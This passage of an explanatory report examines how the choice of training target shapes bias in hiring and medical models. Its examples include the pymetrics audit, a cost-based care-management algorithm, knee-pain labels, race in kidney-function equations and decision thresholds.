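An auditor can see how much the choice of target matters by comparing whom each target would select. Suppose the auditor ranks 100 employees by calls per hour and again by problems solved, and takes the top 20 each time. Eight people are on both lists. Two of the 12 who are only on the calls list belong to group B, compared with seven of the 12 who are only on the problems list, so group B gets five fewer places when the target is calls per hour. The auditor can read the files of those 24 people to see which list better matches the construct. To compare applicants instead of employees, the auditor retrains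 the model on each target and ranks the same applicants with each version.

Finally, the auditor records who chose the target, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. An employer may have chosen calls per hour only because the phone system logs it, which is a much weaker reason than evidence that it measures good work.

### What the usual targets measure

| Target | What earns a high score | Whom it may disadvantage | What it leaves out |
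|---|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decisions | Looking like people whom recruiters chose | Groups that recruiters undervalued | How anyone did the job |
| Managers' ratings | Impressing a manager | Groups that managers underrate | Work that managers don't see |
| Length of stay | Staying, for whatever reason | People who left because of poor treatment, and groups the company began hiring recently | Quality of work |
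| Output | Producing a lot of what the employer counts | People with worse shifts, sales areas or managers | Quality, and help given to colleagues |
| Resemblance to current high performers | Sharing traits with a small set of employees | Capable people who work differently | Whether those traits matter for the job |

A vendor could describe a model as "trained on your hiring decisions" whether it predicts whom recruiters will pick for an interview or who will get the job after one. *Hiring as Exploration* compared these two kinds of model using 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Each model picked its top quarter of the applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. Of the people on either list, only 13% were on both, which is about what two random lists would share. Of those picked only by the model that predicted recruiters'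 choices, 7% got the job, compared with 18% of those picked only by the other model.

Managers' ratings at least concern the work itself, but two ratings from the same managers can favour different groups. Benson, Li and Shue studied about 30,000 management-track employees at a North American retail chain. Women got higher ratings than men for performance but 8.3% lower ratings for potential, and they were 14% less likely to be promoted, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. A model trained on the performance ratings would tend to favour women, while one trained on the potential ratings would tend to favour men. The potential ratings also seem to have been too low for women. Benson and colleagues found that women went on to outperform men with the same potential rating, and that managers kept rating these women's potential low even after they had done better than predicted.

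Length of stay is easy to measure, but people leave for many reasons. Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022), in *Don’t let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, note that retention can depend on the work environment. If managers treat one group badly, its members may leave sooner, and a model trained on length of stay will give lower scores to applicants who resemble them. Start dates can also distort this target. If a company first hired women for a role two years ago, a label that counts months so far will make them look worse than men who joined a decade ago. It would be better to record whether each person stayed for at least a year, and leave out anyone who joined less than a year ago.

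Output depends on working conditions, even though it looks more objective. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) studied cashiers in a French grocery chain whose schedules paired them with different managers almost at random. They measured managers' bias with an Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people link groups with good or bad words. On shifts with a biased manager, minority cashiers, but not others, were absent more often, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Glover and colleagues think this is because biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort.

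Minority cashiers outperformed majority cashiers under unbiased managers, but the two groups performed equally well when averaged over all shifts. An auditor who saw only the averages might conclude that output was a fair target. Suppose one cashier scans 20 items a minute under an unbiased manager and 18 under a biased one, while a colleague always scans 19. If the first cashier works half their shifts with each manager, both average 19, and the averages don't show that the first is faster when treated fairly. An auditor with shift records can check for this by comparing the same people's output under different managers.

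Some models compare a company's best employees with people in general. This can favour traits unrelated to job performance. Suppose 80% of a company's best salespeople are cautious, but so are 80% of its worst, because the company has always hired cautious people. If only 40% of people in general are cautious, the model will favour caution because it is twice as common among the best salespeople. Comparing the best salespeople with the worst would show that caution makes no difference among the people the company hired.

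### Interviewing less familiar candidates

A company that interviews only people who resemble its past successes doesn't find out how anyone else would have done. *Hiring as Exploration* tests a model that picks some unfamiliar candidates on purpose. Like a conventional model, it predicts each applicant's chance of getting the job and accepting it after an interview. It then adds a bonus for applicants who differ from those in the training data:

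$$\text{score}(x) = \hat{p}(x) + 1.96\,B(x), \qquad B(x) = \sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^{\top} V^{-1} (x-\bar{x})}$$

The first term is the predicted chance for an applicant with features *x*. In the second, *x̄* is the average of the features in the training data, and *V* grows with the number and variety of people in the data. Suppose the only feature is whether someone attended a community college, and 10 of 1,000 past interviewees did. *B* is about 0.31 for a new applicant who attended one and 0.003 for someone who didn't. After the company interviews 90 more people from community colleges, *B* falls to about 0.10 for the next such applicant. The bonus shrinks as the company learns about a group, so the applicants' results matter more.

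The researchers applied both models to 39,947 applications from 2018 and early 2019, using each to select as many people for interviews as the company's recruiters had. About 13% of the applicants were Black or Hispanic.

| | Recruiters | Conventional model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |
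| Interviewees who get the job (estimated for the models) | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The choice of target also affected these results. When the researchers trained the models to predict job offers, whether or not the applicant accepted, the Black or Hispanic share fell to less than 2% for the conventional model and about 15% for the exploring one. An employer wouldn't know from the word "hired" that counting acceptances could matter this much.

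The demographic figures are more reliable than the success rates, because the researchers knew every applicant's race but knew the outcome only for those the recruiters interviewed. They estimated the other outcomes from those of interviewees with similar recorded details. They also looked at people who got an interview only because they happened to draw a lenient screener. Among them, 8.5% of those with high exploring scores got the job, compared with 6.3% of those with low scores. That difference is smaller than its standard error, so this check only weakly supports the claim that the model finds better candidates.

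Because the outcome is the company's own hiring decision, interviewers' prejudice would also distort what the exploring model learns, and it could stop picking unfamiliar candidates. The researchers wanted to check against job performance, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had performance ratings. In a sample of 180 employees, those the recruiters were more likely to pick were less likely to get a top rating, while higher scores from the models went with slightly more top ratings. This suggests that the recruiters weren't passing over easy hires to find better workers, but the sample is too small and selective to show much more.

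The researchers also saw no sign that either model learned during the 16 months, so the evidence for a long-term benefit from exploring comes from theory and simulations. To test it, a company would need to run the model live and follow the people it hired.

### What vendors disclosed about their targets

In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 assessment vendors to find out what their models predicted. Eight built assessments from data on a client's past and current employees, and generally let the client choose the outcome to predict, such as performance reviews, sales or length of stay. An auditor who questioned only the vendor might therefore find that nobody there had chosen the outcome.

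Other vendors either asked experts to decide which traits a job needed or didn't explain what they predicted. They scored applicants on traits such as "grit" and combined the scores into a measure of "fit". One company, 8 and Above, offered a profile of more than 60 traits from a 30-second video. These traits are constructs too, and Raghavan and colleagues warn that different tests of the same trait don't agree perfectly, so there may be no objective standard for checking a new test.

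Good & Co. and Teamscope also measured how well a candidate would fit a particular team. This makes an audit harder because each team could have its own model, with very few people to test it on. Judging fit also leaves room for personal preference. *Hiring as Exploration* cites a study in which recruiters at elite firms favoured applicants who shared their hobbies, such as squash.

Fifteen of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, but 13 published nothing about validation, which means checking that an assessment measures what it should. Unusually, Good & Co. published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questions, but not of the algorithm that recommended people on "culture fit". Raghavan and colleagues looked only at public websites, so vendors may have done more in private, and their practices may have changed since.

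### What the pymetrics audit examined

One of those vendors, pymetrics, let outsiders examine its code. Its model used the last target in the table above, resemblance to current high performers. A client identified employees who did well in a role, typically 50 to 100, and they played twelve games that measured traits such as how they made decisions. The company then trained a model to distinguish these employees from a sample of other players, chosen to resemble likely applicants.

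*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues) describes an audit of pymetrics that researchers at Northeastern University carried out in summer 2020. They wanted to know whether pymetrics used the four-fifths rule to test its models for unequal selection, as it claimed. They read the source code, examined material from seven client projects and ran tests on the data from one of them.

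The code calculated impact ratios correctly for two gender groups and five racial or ethnic groups, and it didn't use those attributes to train the model. The auditors also tried and failed to get a biased model past the check by corrupting the data on high performers. The software didn't stop employees from releasing an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. Some groups had more missing game results than others, but filling the gaps in different ways didn't substantially change the impact ratios. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed.

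The auditors did not examine the target. Before the audit began, they decided not to assess whether the games measured human abilities or whether those abilities led to good job performance, saying both questions were beyond their expertise as computer scientists. The company showed them a confidential presentation of its own validation studies, and they encouraged it to publish the results.

In some attempts at the corrupted-data test, pymetrics's software trained a model with acceptable impact ratios. The auditors rightly counted that as a success for the fairness check. But the corrupted data no longer reliably showed which employees did the job well, so a model could pass this audit while selecting people for the wrong traits.

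An auditor examining the training target would also want to know how pymetrics chose the high performers. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues explain in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that performance measures varied between clients, and that pymetrics staff reduced them to a single training label. If no model was both accurate and fair enough, staff could work with the client to change how it chose high performers. This change could correct a biased measure, or replace a good one with any measure that gave acceptable ratios. An auditor would need each version of the label and the reason for each change to tell which had happened.

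The audit's independence is also open to question. Pymetrics paid for it through a grant to the university, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. But the auditors received the money before delivering their findings, published the contract, and kept the right to report bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix them. Wilson and colleagues say that the pymetrics authors didn't write or alter the methods or results. These protections are reasonable, and the audit is limited more by its narrow scope than by its funding.

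### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

Coston's test checks whether a model trained to find good candidates predicts something like their race or sex instead. A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't capture things it isn't meant to measure. In the admissions example, the model predicts whether a law student's first-year grades will be above the median, using an entrance test score and undergraduate grades. The test works like this:

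1. The auditor chooses permissible outcomes, which are acceptable signs of success. Here they are first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The auditor also chooses an impermissible outcome, such as race.
2. Using data set aside for this purpose, the auditor calibrates the model's score to each outcome separately. This means fitting a curve that converts the score into a probability of good grades, another that converts it into a probability of passing the bar, and another that converts it into a probability of being white.
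3. On new cases, the auditor calculates the loss for each outcome.
4. The auditor compares the losses. A model with discriminant validity should have a higher expected loss for race than for the permissible outcomes.
5. If the data give strong enough evidence of this, the auditor declares discriminant validity established. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

With one permissible outcome *y* and an impermissible outcome *ỹ*, the comparison for person *i* is

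$$\Delta_i = \ell(\tilde{y}_i, \tilde{p}_i) - \ell(y_i, p_i)$$

where *p* and *p̃* are the calibrated probabilities. The test starts from the assumption that the average difference is zero or less, meaning the model predicts race at least as well as grades. It rejects that assumption only if such strong evidence against it would arise by chance at most 5% of the time. With three permissible outcomes, the auditor ranks each person's four losses from lowest to highest. If race were interchangeable with the others, its average rank would be 2.5, so the auditor checks whether its actual rank is higher than chance would explain.

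Coston's test established discriminant validity for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. The test did not establish discriminant validity for race, because race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people.

A failure like this is inconclusive because the test may often fail to approve a sound model, especially with little data. It limits only how often it approves an unsound model, meaning one that predicts race as well as success. Suppose an auditor tests 100 sound models and 100 unsound ones. The test approves 5 of the unsound models and, because the samples are small, only 40 of the sound ones. Of the 155 models with an inconclusive result, 60 are sound. Coston recommends collecting more data first and, if the result persists, asking whether the target or the whole task is at fault.

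The method has another problem, which affects both results. Even after calibration, a lopsided outcome is easier to predict than an evenly split one. About 93% of the people in the admissions data are white. If a score were pure noise, the best calibrated prediction would give everyone a 93% chance of being white, with an average loss of about 0.25. For grades above or below the median, the best prediction would be 50%, with a loss of 0.69. The noise would appear to predict race much better than it predicts grades. If instead the permissible outcome were lopsided and the impermissible one evenly split, a useless score could pass.

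The AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, supports both of Coston's conclusions. It was 0.89 for race, compared with 0.76 for passing the bar and about 0.63 to 0.65 for grades, so the score tracked race more closely than success. For gender it was 0.50, no better than chance. Coston cautions against relying on such figures without allowing for random variation, but an auditor can add margins of error.

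Coston tested a second model, trained to hide race. It also failed to establish discriminant validity, even though the correlation between its score and race fell from 0.39 to 0.10. The base-rate problem may explain this failure too. If noise can fail the test, the model's failure is weak evidence about whether the training worked.

To apply the test to hiring, an auditor might use supervisors' ratings and sales as permissible outcomes and sex as the impermissible one. But a model that accurately copies biased ratings could still pass, just as one that copies faulty medical records would.

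### Does a job-related target justify unequal selection?

An employer whose model selects groups at different rates may argue under US law that the model's target measures what the job requires. Raghavan and colleagues explain that a person challenging a hiring procedure must first show a substantial gap in selection rates. The employer can then defend the procedure as valid and necessary for the business. The challenger can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer about as well with a smaller gap. Salem and colleagues report that some scholars go further, arguing that any job-related target is a valid defence, which would make unequal outcomes irrelevant.

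There is a good argument against requiring a hiring model to select groups at equal rates. If a job requires fluent Portuguese, a model that predicts fluency will favour some groups, and changing its scores to equalise selection would send the employer people who can't do the work. The American Psychological Association's standards for hiring tests also reject the view that fairness requires equal outcomes, and focus on whether a test systematically overestimates or underestimates a group's performance.

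A target can be related to the job and still put a group at an unfair disadvantage. Scanning speed is part of a cashier's work, but in the French stores it also reflected how managers treated minority staff. A target can also cover only part of a job. Suppose success depends equally on two skills, and group B averages 10 points lower than group A on the first and 10 points higher on the second. The groups are equally good at the job, but a model that predicts only the first skill will select fewer people from group B. Raghavan and colleagues describe a growing consensus that cognitive tests have this effect. The tests predict performance to some extent, but they often disadvantage minority candidates who would do the job about as well as white candidates.

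The employer also has to show that the model predicts the target well. The conventional model in *Hiring as Exploration* had an AUROC of only 0.64. Such a model can still be useful to a company with thousands of applicants, but its rejection of any particular person is weak evidence that they were less suitable.

The same study shows why an auditor should look for alternatives before accepting the defence. By the study's estimates, the exploring model's hiring success was 5 percentage points lower than the conventional model's, but it selected almost six times as many Black and Hispanic applicants for interview. That version used race as an input, which could itself be unlawful. When race, ethnicity and gender were removed from the inputs, 14% of the applicants selected were Black or Hispanic, still more than three times the conventional model's share, and hiring success fell only slightly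 further. Another alternative, which made the conventional model match the racial mix of the applicants in each batch, worked less well, and only about 10% of the applicants it selected were likely to get the job.

Equalizing selection rates can also mean that nobody checks whether the assessment works. Under the US guidelines, an employer has to validate a selection procedure only if it produces a substantial gap in selection rates between groups. Raghavan and colleagues point out that a vendor who removes the gap in advance spares its clients the legal duty to show that the assessment works. An auditor should ask for a validation study anyway, since a model can select every group at the same rate and still be bad at finding people who can do the job.

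## What does a medical model count as illness or need?

Like employers, hospitals and insurers have difficulty choosing a target, because their records contain bills, diagnosis codes and radiologists' grades, but not a person's need for care. The best-studied case is a model that US health systems used to decide who should get extra help. Its developer chose medical costs as the target.

### Spending as a stand-in for need

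In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that ranks patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems try to enrol the patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

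The algorithm allocated extra care and did not diagnose anyone, but the labels for diagnostic models can also depend on who gets care. Coots and colleagues give the example of diabetes, where a developer could take the label from a blood test or from asking people whether a doctor has ever told them they have the disease. A model trained on the second label predicts diagnoses, so it may underestimate the risk of diabetes in groups with less access to care.

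The cost algorithm predicted a patient's total spending in one year from the previous year's insurance claims. The data included age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues had data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all of whom had insurance. The researchers also knew the algorithm's target and had the patients' later bills, diagnoses and test results, so they could check the same scores against both costs and health.

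| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm's cost predictions were well calibrated for both groups, but Black patients with the same score were considerably sicker. A count of conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe diabetes. The difference in long-term blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

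This happened because the algorithm predicted costs, and Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had more emergency visits and dialysis but less surgery and specialist care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have trouble reaching a doctor even when insured, because of transport, work or childcare, and that distrust and doctors' biases reduce care further. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because accurate predictions would still be lower for Black patients than for equally sick white patients.

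To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how large the disparity was, but a hospital shouldn't expect the same rise from a better model. The swaps relied on the illnesses patients actually had that year, which a model can only predict.

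### Trying other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data. The models differed only in their label, which was total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes each model's highest-scoring 3% of the remaining patients.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
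|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first label to the third, even though all three models predicted all three outcomes fairly well. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which label to use.

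Obermeyer and colleagues argue that these programmes don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. If that is right, avoidable costs are a better target than total costs, even for an insurer that runs the programme partly to save money. Choosing them would also have raised the share of Black patients by half.

None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that the people with the greatest needs benefit most, but some very ill patients may gain little from an extra nurse, while a less ill patient who keeps missing appointments may gain a lot. To measure the benefit, a health system would have to compare similar people with and without the programme.

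Doctors helped decide who enrolled, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was tested on the developer's data, not in hospitals using a revised product, although the researchers hoped to include the improvement in a later version.

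The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, which a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary sold. New York regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth was more defensive in public, replying that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The study also found that the model predicted cost well, but an auditor who accepted this as a defence would never find a badly chosen target.

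Cost is also a convenient measure because many datasets include it and it needs no cleaning, as Obermeyer told Scientific American in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The Society of Actuaries compared the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. The 2026 review by Zhao and colleagues suggests that reliance on cost has continued since the racial bias was reported.

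### Can software pick the label?

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare targets because they had detailed records on nearly 50,000 people. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a check for developers who have only a small sample. It estimates how hard each group's data are to learn under each candidate label. If "high need" means the same thing for Black and white patients, a model should need a similar amount of data to learn what high-need patients look like in each group.

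The method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them. It works like this:

1. The developer takes a small sample with equal numbers from each group and attaches every candidate label.
2. For each group and label, the developer trains the autoencoder on samples of increasing size and records the reconstruction error each time.
3. The developer fits a curve to those errors. How sharply the curve bends (its second derivative) gives a number called AEq. A higher number means the data are harder to learn, and each extra point corresponds to a doubling of the estimated sample size.
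4. The developer compares the groups' numbers under each label and prefers the label with the smallest difference.
5. The developer repeats the calculation with the groups combined. If the combined number is no higher than the separate ones, collecting balanced data should be enough. If it is higher, the developer should collect more data from the disadvantaged group.

Gulamali and colleagues tried this on 1,024 patients from the cost data, 3% of the patients they had. Among high-risk patients, the difference between Black and white patients was 0.47 when total costs were the label, so one group would need about 1.4 times as many samples as the other. With active chronic conditions as the label, they detected no difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, which allows for a small difference, but one well below that for costs. Among low-risk patients, the groups differed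 under all three labels, though least for chronic conditions.

This is encouraging, since a small sample led to the label that Obermeyer and colleagues had favoured. But the researchers knew the answer in advance, and AEquity contains no information about what patients need. Two groups can be equally easy to learn under a label that is wrong for both, and they can differ under a correct label, for example because one group has a wider range of illnesses. The method can give an auditor a reason to question a label, but people still have to propose the candidate labels and justify their choice.

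The researchers' chest X-ray experiments tested a different use. They had no better labels to compare, so they used AEquity only to decide whose X-rays to add to the training data. These are some of the AUROCs for a standard image model:

| Finding | White patients, before and after | Black patients, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.68, 0.70 |
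| Atelectasis | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.64, 0.69 |
| Consolidation | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.65, 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.75, 0.76 |

Gulamali and colleagues report that the racial gap shrank by 29% to 96.5% across nine findings. The 96.5% reduction was for an enlarged heart, where the gap started at only about 0.01. For consolidation, the gap narrowed, but the model got worse for everyone. The result for atelectasis is more impressive.

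With a larger and more accurate model, AEquity recommended changing the mix of patients for only five of the nine findings, and the effects were small. The AUROC for pneumonia in Black patients rose from 0.771 to 0.784, but the model did slightly worse on atelectasis and pneumothorax for both groups. The researchers acknowledge that AEquity can't identify the cause of a difference, and that a developer who finds distorted labels still has to pay experts for new ones.

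### Whose account of illness should be the label?

Bills, diagnosis codes and radiologists' reports all come from the health system, but patients can supply labels too. Obermeyer later worked on a study, summarised in slides from the National Academies, that trained a model on patients' own reports of knee pain.

Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays show the same amount of arthritis. The extra pain may have a cause outside the knee, such as stress, or the usual way of grading X-rays may miss some of the damage. Radiologists use a scale from 0 to 4 that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations.

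The researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from 2,877 US patients to predict how much pain each patient reported in each knee, then tested it on 1,295 others. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was 9.7 points among people with the same grade from radiologists, and 6.1 among people with the same score from the network. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's scores for 43%. The network's scores also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32%, compared with 16% for the grades) and education (30%, compared with 8%).

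Radiologists still had some influence on the training. The network minimised

$$(y - \hat{y})^2 + \lambda \sum_j (c_j - \hat{c}_j)^2$$

where *y* is the patient's reported pain and each *c* is a feature that radiologists had graded, such as bone spurs. The second term steers the network towards medically meaningful features, but the researchers chose its weight, λ, according to which value best predicted pain.

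The new label changed who might qualify for a knee replacement. The researchers counted a knee as potentially eligible if the patient had severe pain and the X-ray showed severe damage. They then replaced the radiologists' grades with the network's scores, keeping the total number of severely damaged knees the same. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show that the additional operations would have relieved anyone's pain.

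The patients in the training data mattered as well as the label. When the researchers removed all Black patients from training, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did, compared with 4.9 times as much when it was trained on diverse sets of the same size.

Nobody knows which features of the knee the network uses, and it may be relying on something medically irrelevant. Researchers at Dartmouth Health took knee X-rays from the same research project and trained models to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Medical Independent (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. A knee doesn't reveal what someone eats or drinks, so the models must have used something else that correlates with it, such as differences in X-ray equipment.

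The pain researchers checked for this by training on four of the project's five sites and testing on the fifth. On average, the network still accounted for 31% of the racial gap at the new site, compared with 7% for the radiologists' grades. Quirks of a single site therefore can't explain most of the result, though the drop from 43% means the network may have used some shortcuts.

Patients' own reports of pain are a strong candidate for the label here, because relieving pain is a main purpose of the surgery. But stress can make pain worse, and people may use a pain scale differently. The study reduces this problem by giving the network only the X-ray, so the score mostly excludes pain with no visible cause. For an early tumour that causes no symptoms, a biopsy is a much better label, because the patient has nothing to report. It seems sensible to prefer the label closest to what the treatment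 should improve. According to the National Academies slides, every hospital has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays matched to patients' reports of pain are much harder to find.

Experts' definitions of a disease can also leave out what matters most to one group. Coots and colleagues describe the Framingham Risk Score, which predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, a condition with higher rates among Black Americans. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations predict both. Some lung cancer models predict the years of life that screening would add, which seems a better measure of benefit than the chance of cancer. These models could give Black Americans lower priority for screening because their life expectancy is shorter on average, partly due to poverty and where they live.

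### Race in the kidney equation

A simple formula can contain the same kind of judgement as a neural network. Doctors estimate a patient's glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* reports that race was added to a widely used equation in 2000 because Black participants in the study behind it had higher creatinine levels than white participants with the same GFR.

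The equations multiplied a Black patient's estimated GFR by a fixed number, raising it by about 16% to 21%, according to Oza (2026), a reporter for STAT. This affected access to transplants because a patient needs a GFR below 20 to start earning priority on the waiting list, according to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado. Suppose a Black patient and a non-Black patient have identical test results that give an estimate of 18. A 16% increase raises the Black patient's estimate to about 21, so only the other patient starts earning priority.

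Experts disagreed about whether the multiplier corrected an error or introduced one. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes a "duel over accuracy" around the task force that two US kidney organisations set up in 2020. Some thought removing race would be an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought it was unscientific to use a yes-or-no variable for race that ignored ancestry and social circumstances. Coots and colleagues defend the older equations as largely accurate for both racial groups, and argue that simply deleting the multiplier makes Black patients look sicker than they are.

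The objection to the yes-or-no variable is a good one, because a single multiplier for "Black" assumes that creatinine relates to kidney function in the same way in everyone it covers. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* notes that the Black participants in the main US research were African Americans, while those in a European project came from France, Ivory Coast and Congo.

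Even if everyone agreed on the size of the errors, they would still have to decide which errors to risk. A lower estimate of kidney function helps a patient who is waiting for a kidney but can harm one who has cancer, so no multiplier is neutral for both. Doctors reduce the dose of some chemotherapy drugs, or withhold them, when kidney function is low. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients and ten cancer drugs. Removing race from the equation increased the number of patients who would have been ineligible or needed a different dose by between 61% and 163%, depending on the drug.

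US transplant authorities decided that delaying Black patients' transplants was the error to avoid. They have required a race-free equation since July 2022, and in 2023 they told hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. A study of the second policy by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues covered 181,314 transplant candidates (HealthDay, 2026). By June 2025, more than 21,000 people had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, according to epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026). The policy was associated with a short-term increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. Donor kidneys are scarce, so moving some patients up the list moves others down. The case for doing so is that these patients had lost their places under the old rule.

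Responsibility for the multiplier is also in dispute now. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that the United Network for Organ Sharing has asked a court to dismiss a proposed class action over the delays, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate kidney function. If the court accepts that, it may be unclear who was responsible for a value judgement that affected thousands of people.

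Better measurement can settle part of the argument. Coots and colleagues note that adding cystatin C, another substance in the blood, gives estimates of kidney function that are about right for both groups without using race. They think anyone who wants more Black patients to receive kidneys should argue for that openly, instead of relying on an equation that underestimates kidney function. KFF, a US health policy organisation, reports in *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have dropped race-based formulas.

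### How much worse is a missed illness than a false alarm?

Once a model gives a probability of illness, somebody has to decide how high it must be before a doctor acts. Let *p* be the patient's chance of being ill. If the doctor orders a follow-up test, there is a 1 − *p* chance that the patient is healthy and bears the cost of a false alarm. If the doctor does nothing, there is a *p* chance of missing an illness. Acting is better when

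$$p \times C_{\text{miss}} > (1 - p) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

$$t = \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for testing is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Among 100 patients who each have a 10% chance of illness, testing everyone causes 90 false alarms, while testing nobody causes 10 misses, which do as much harm as 90 false alarms.

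An auditor can also work backwards. A threshold *t* implies that a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. Coots and colleagues give the thresholds for lung cancer and diabetes in this table:

| Threshold | How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 2%, for lung cancer screening | 49 |
| 1.5%, for a diabetes blood test | About 66 |

It makes sense to accept more false alarms for diabetes than for lung cancer, because a false alarm for diabetes usually means a needless blood test, while one for lung cancer can mean anxiety, time off work and complications from a biopsy. A developer who leaves the model's threshold at 50% out of habit is treating a missed illness as no worse than an unnecessary test, a judgment few doctors would defend.

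The formula works only if the scores are true probabilities. If training weights pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily as other cases, a 10% threshold on the score flags anyone whose real risk is above about 0.11%, which treats a miss as 891 times as bad as a false alarm.

Biased labels can change the ratio for one group more than another. Suppose again that doctors record 90% of illnesses in group A and 60% in group B, and that a model's scores are therefore 90% of the true risk in group A and 60% in group B. With a 10% threshold, the model flags patients whose true risk is above about 11% in group A and about 17% in group B. The hospital thinks it has set the ratio at nine for everyone, but in effect it treats a miss as eight times as bad as a false alarm in group A and five times as bad in group B.

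Often nobody has chosen the figure of nine. It follows from a developer's default setting or from the number of staff available to handle alerts. The care programme's 97th-percentile cut-off is based on capacity, since a fixed share of patients qualifies however ill they are. Coots and colleagues want people to state their values explicitly and estimate the consequences, but they admit that patients, doctors and payers may disagree about them.

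When one doctor is treating one patient, the patient can say how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm. Someone who would lose a day's pay for a follow-up scan might say only four times as bad, which gives a threshold of 20%. Someone who watched a parent die of the disease might say 19 times, which gives 5%. A hospital using automatic triage can't ask each patient, so it needs a panel that includes both patients and clinicians to choose the number and record it with their reasons.

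If the panel disagrees, an auditor can measure how much it matters by counting the patients whose risk falls between the lowest and highest thresholds. If members' answers range from 4 to 19, the disagreement affects only patients with a risk between 5% and 20%. Similarly, when Coots and colleagues compared diabetes models with and without race as an input, the two models gave 94% of people the same recommendation, and most of the others were so close to the threshold that testing them would have brought little benefit or harm. Adding race improved the estimated overall benefit of screening by just 0.2%. If a hospital finds that a third of its patients fall between the panel's thresholds, the members need to keep discussing where the threshold should be.

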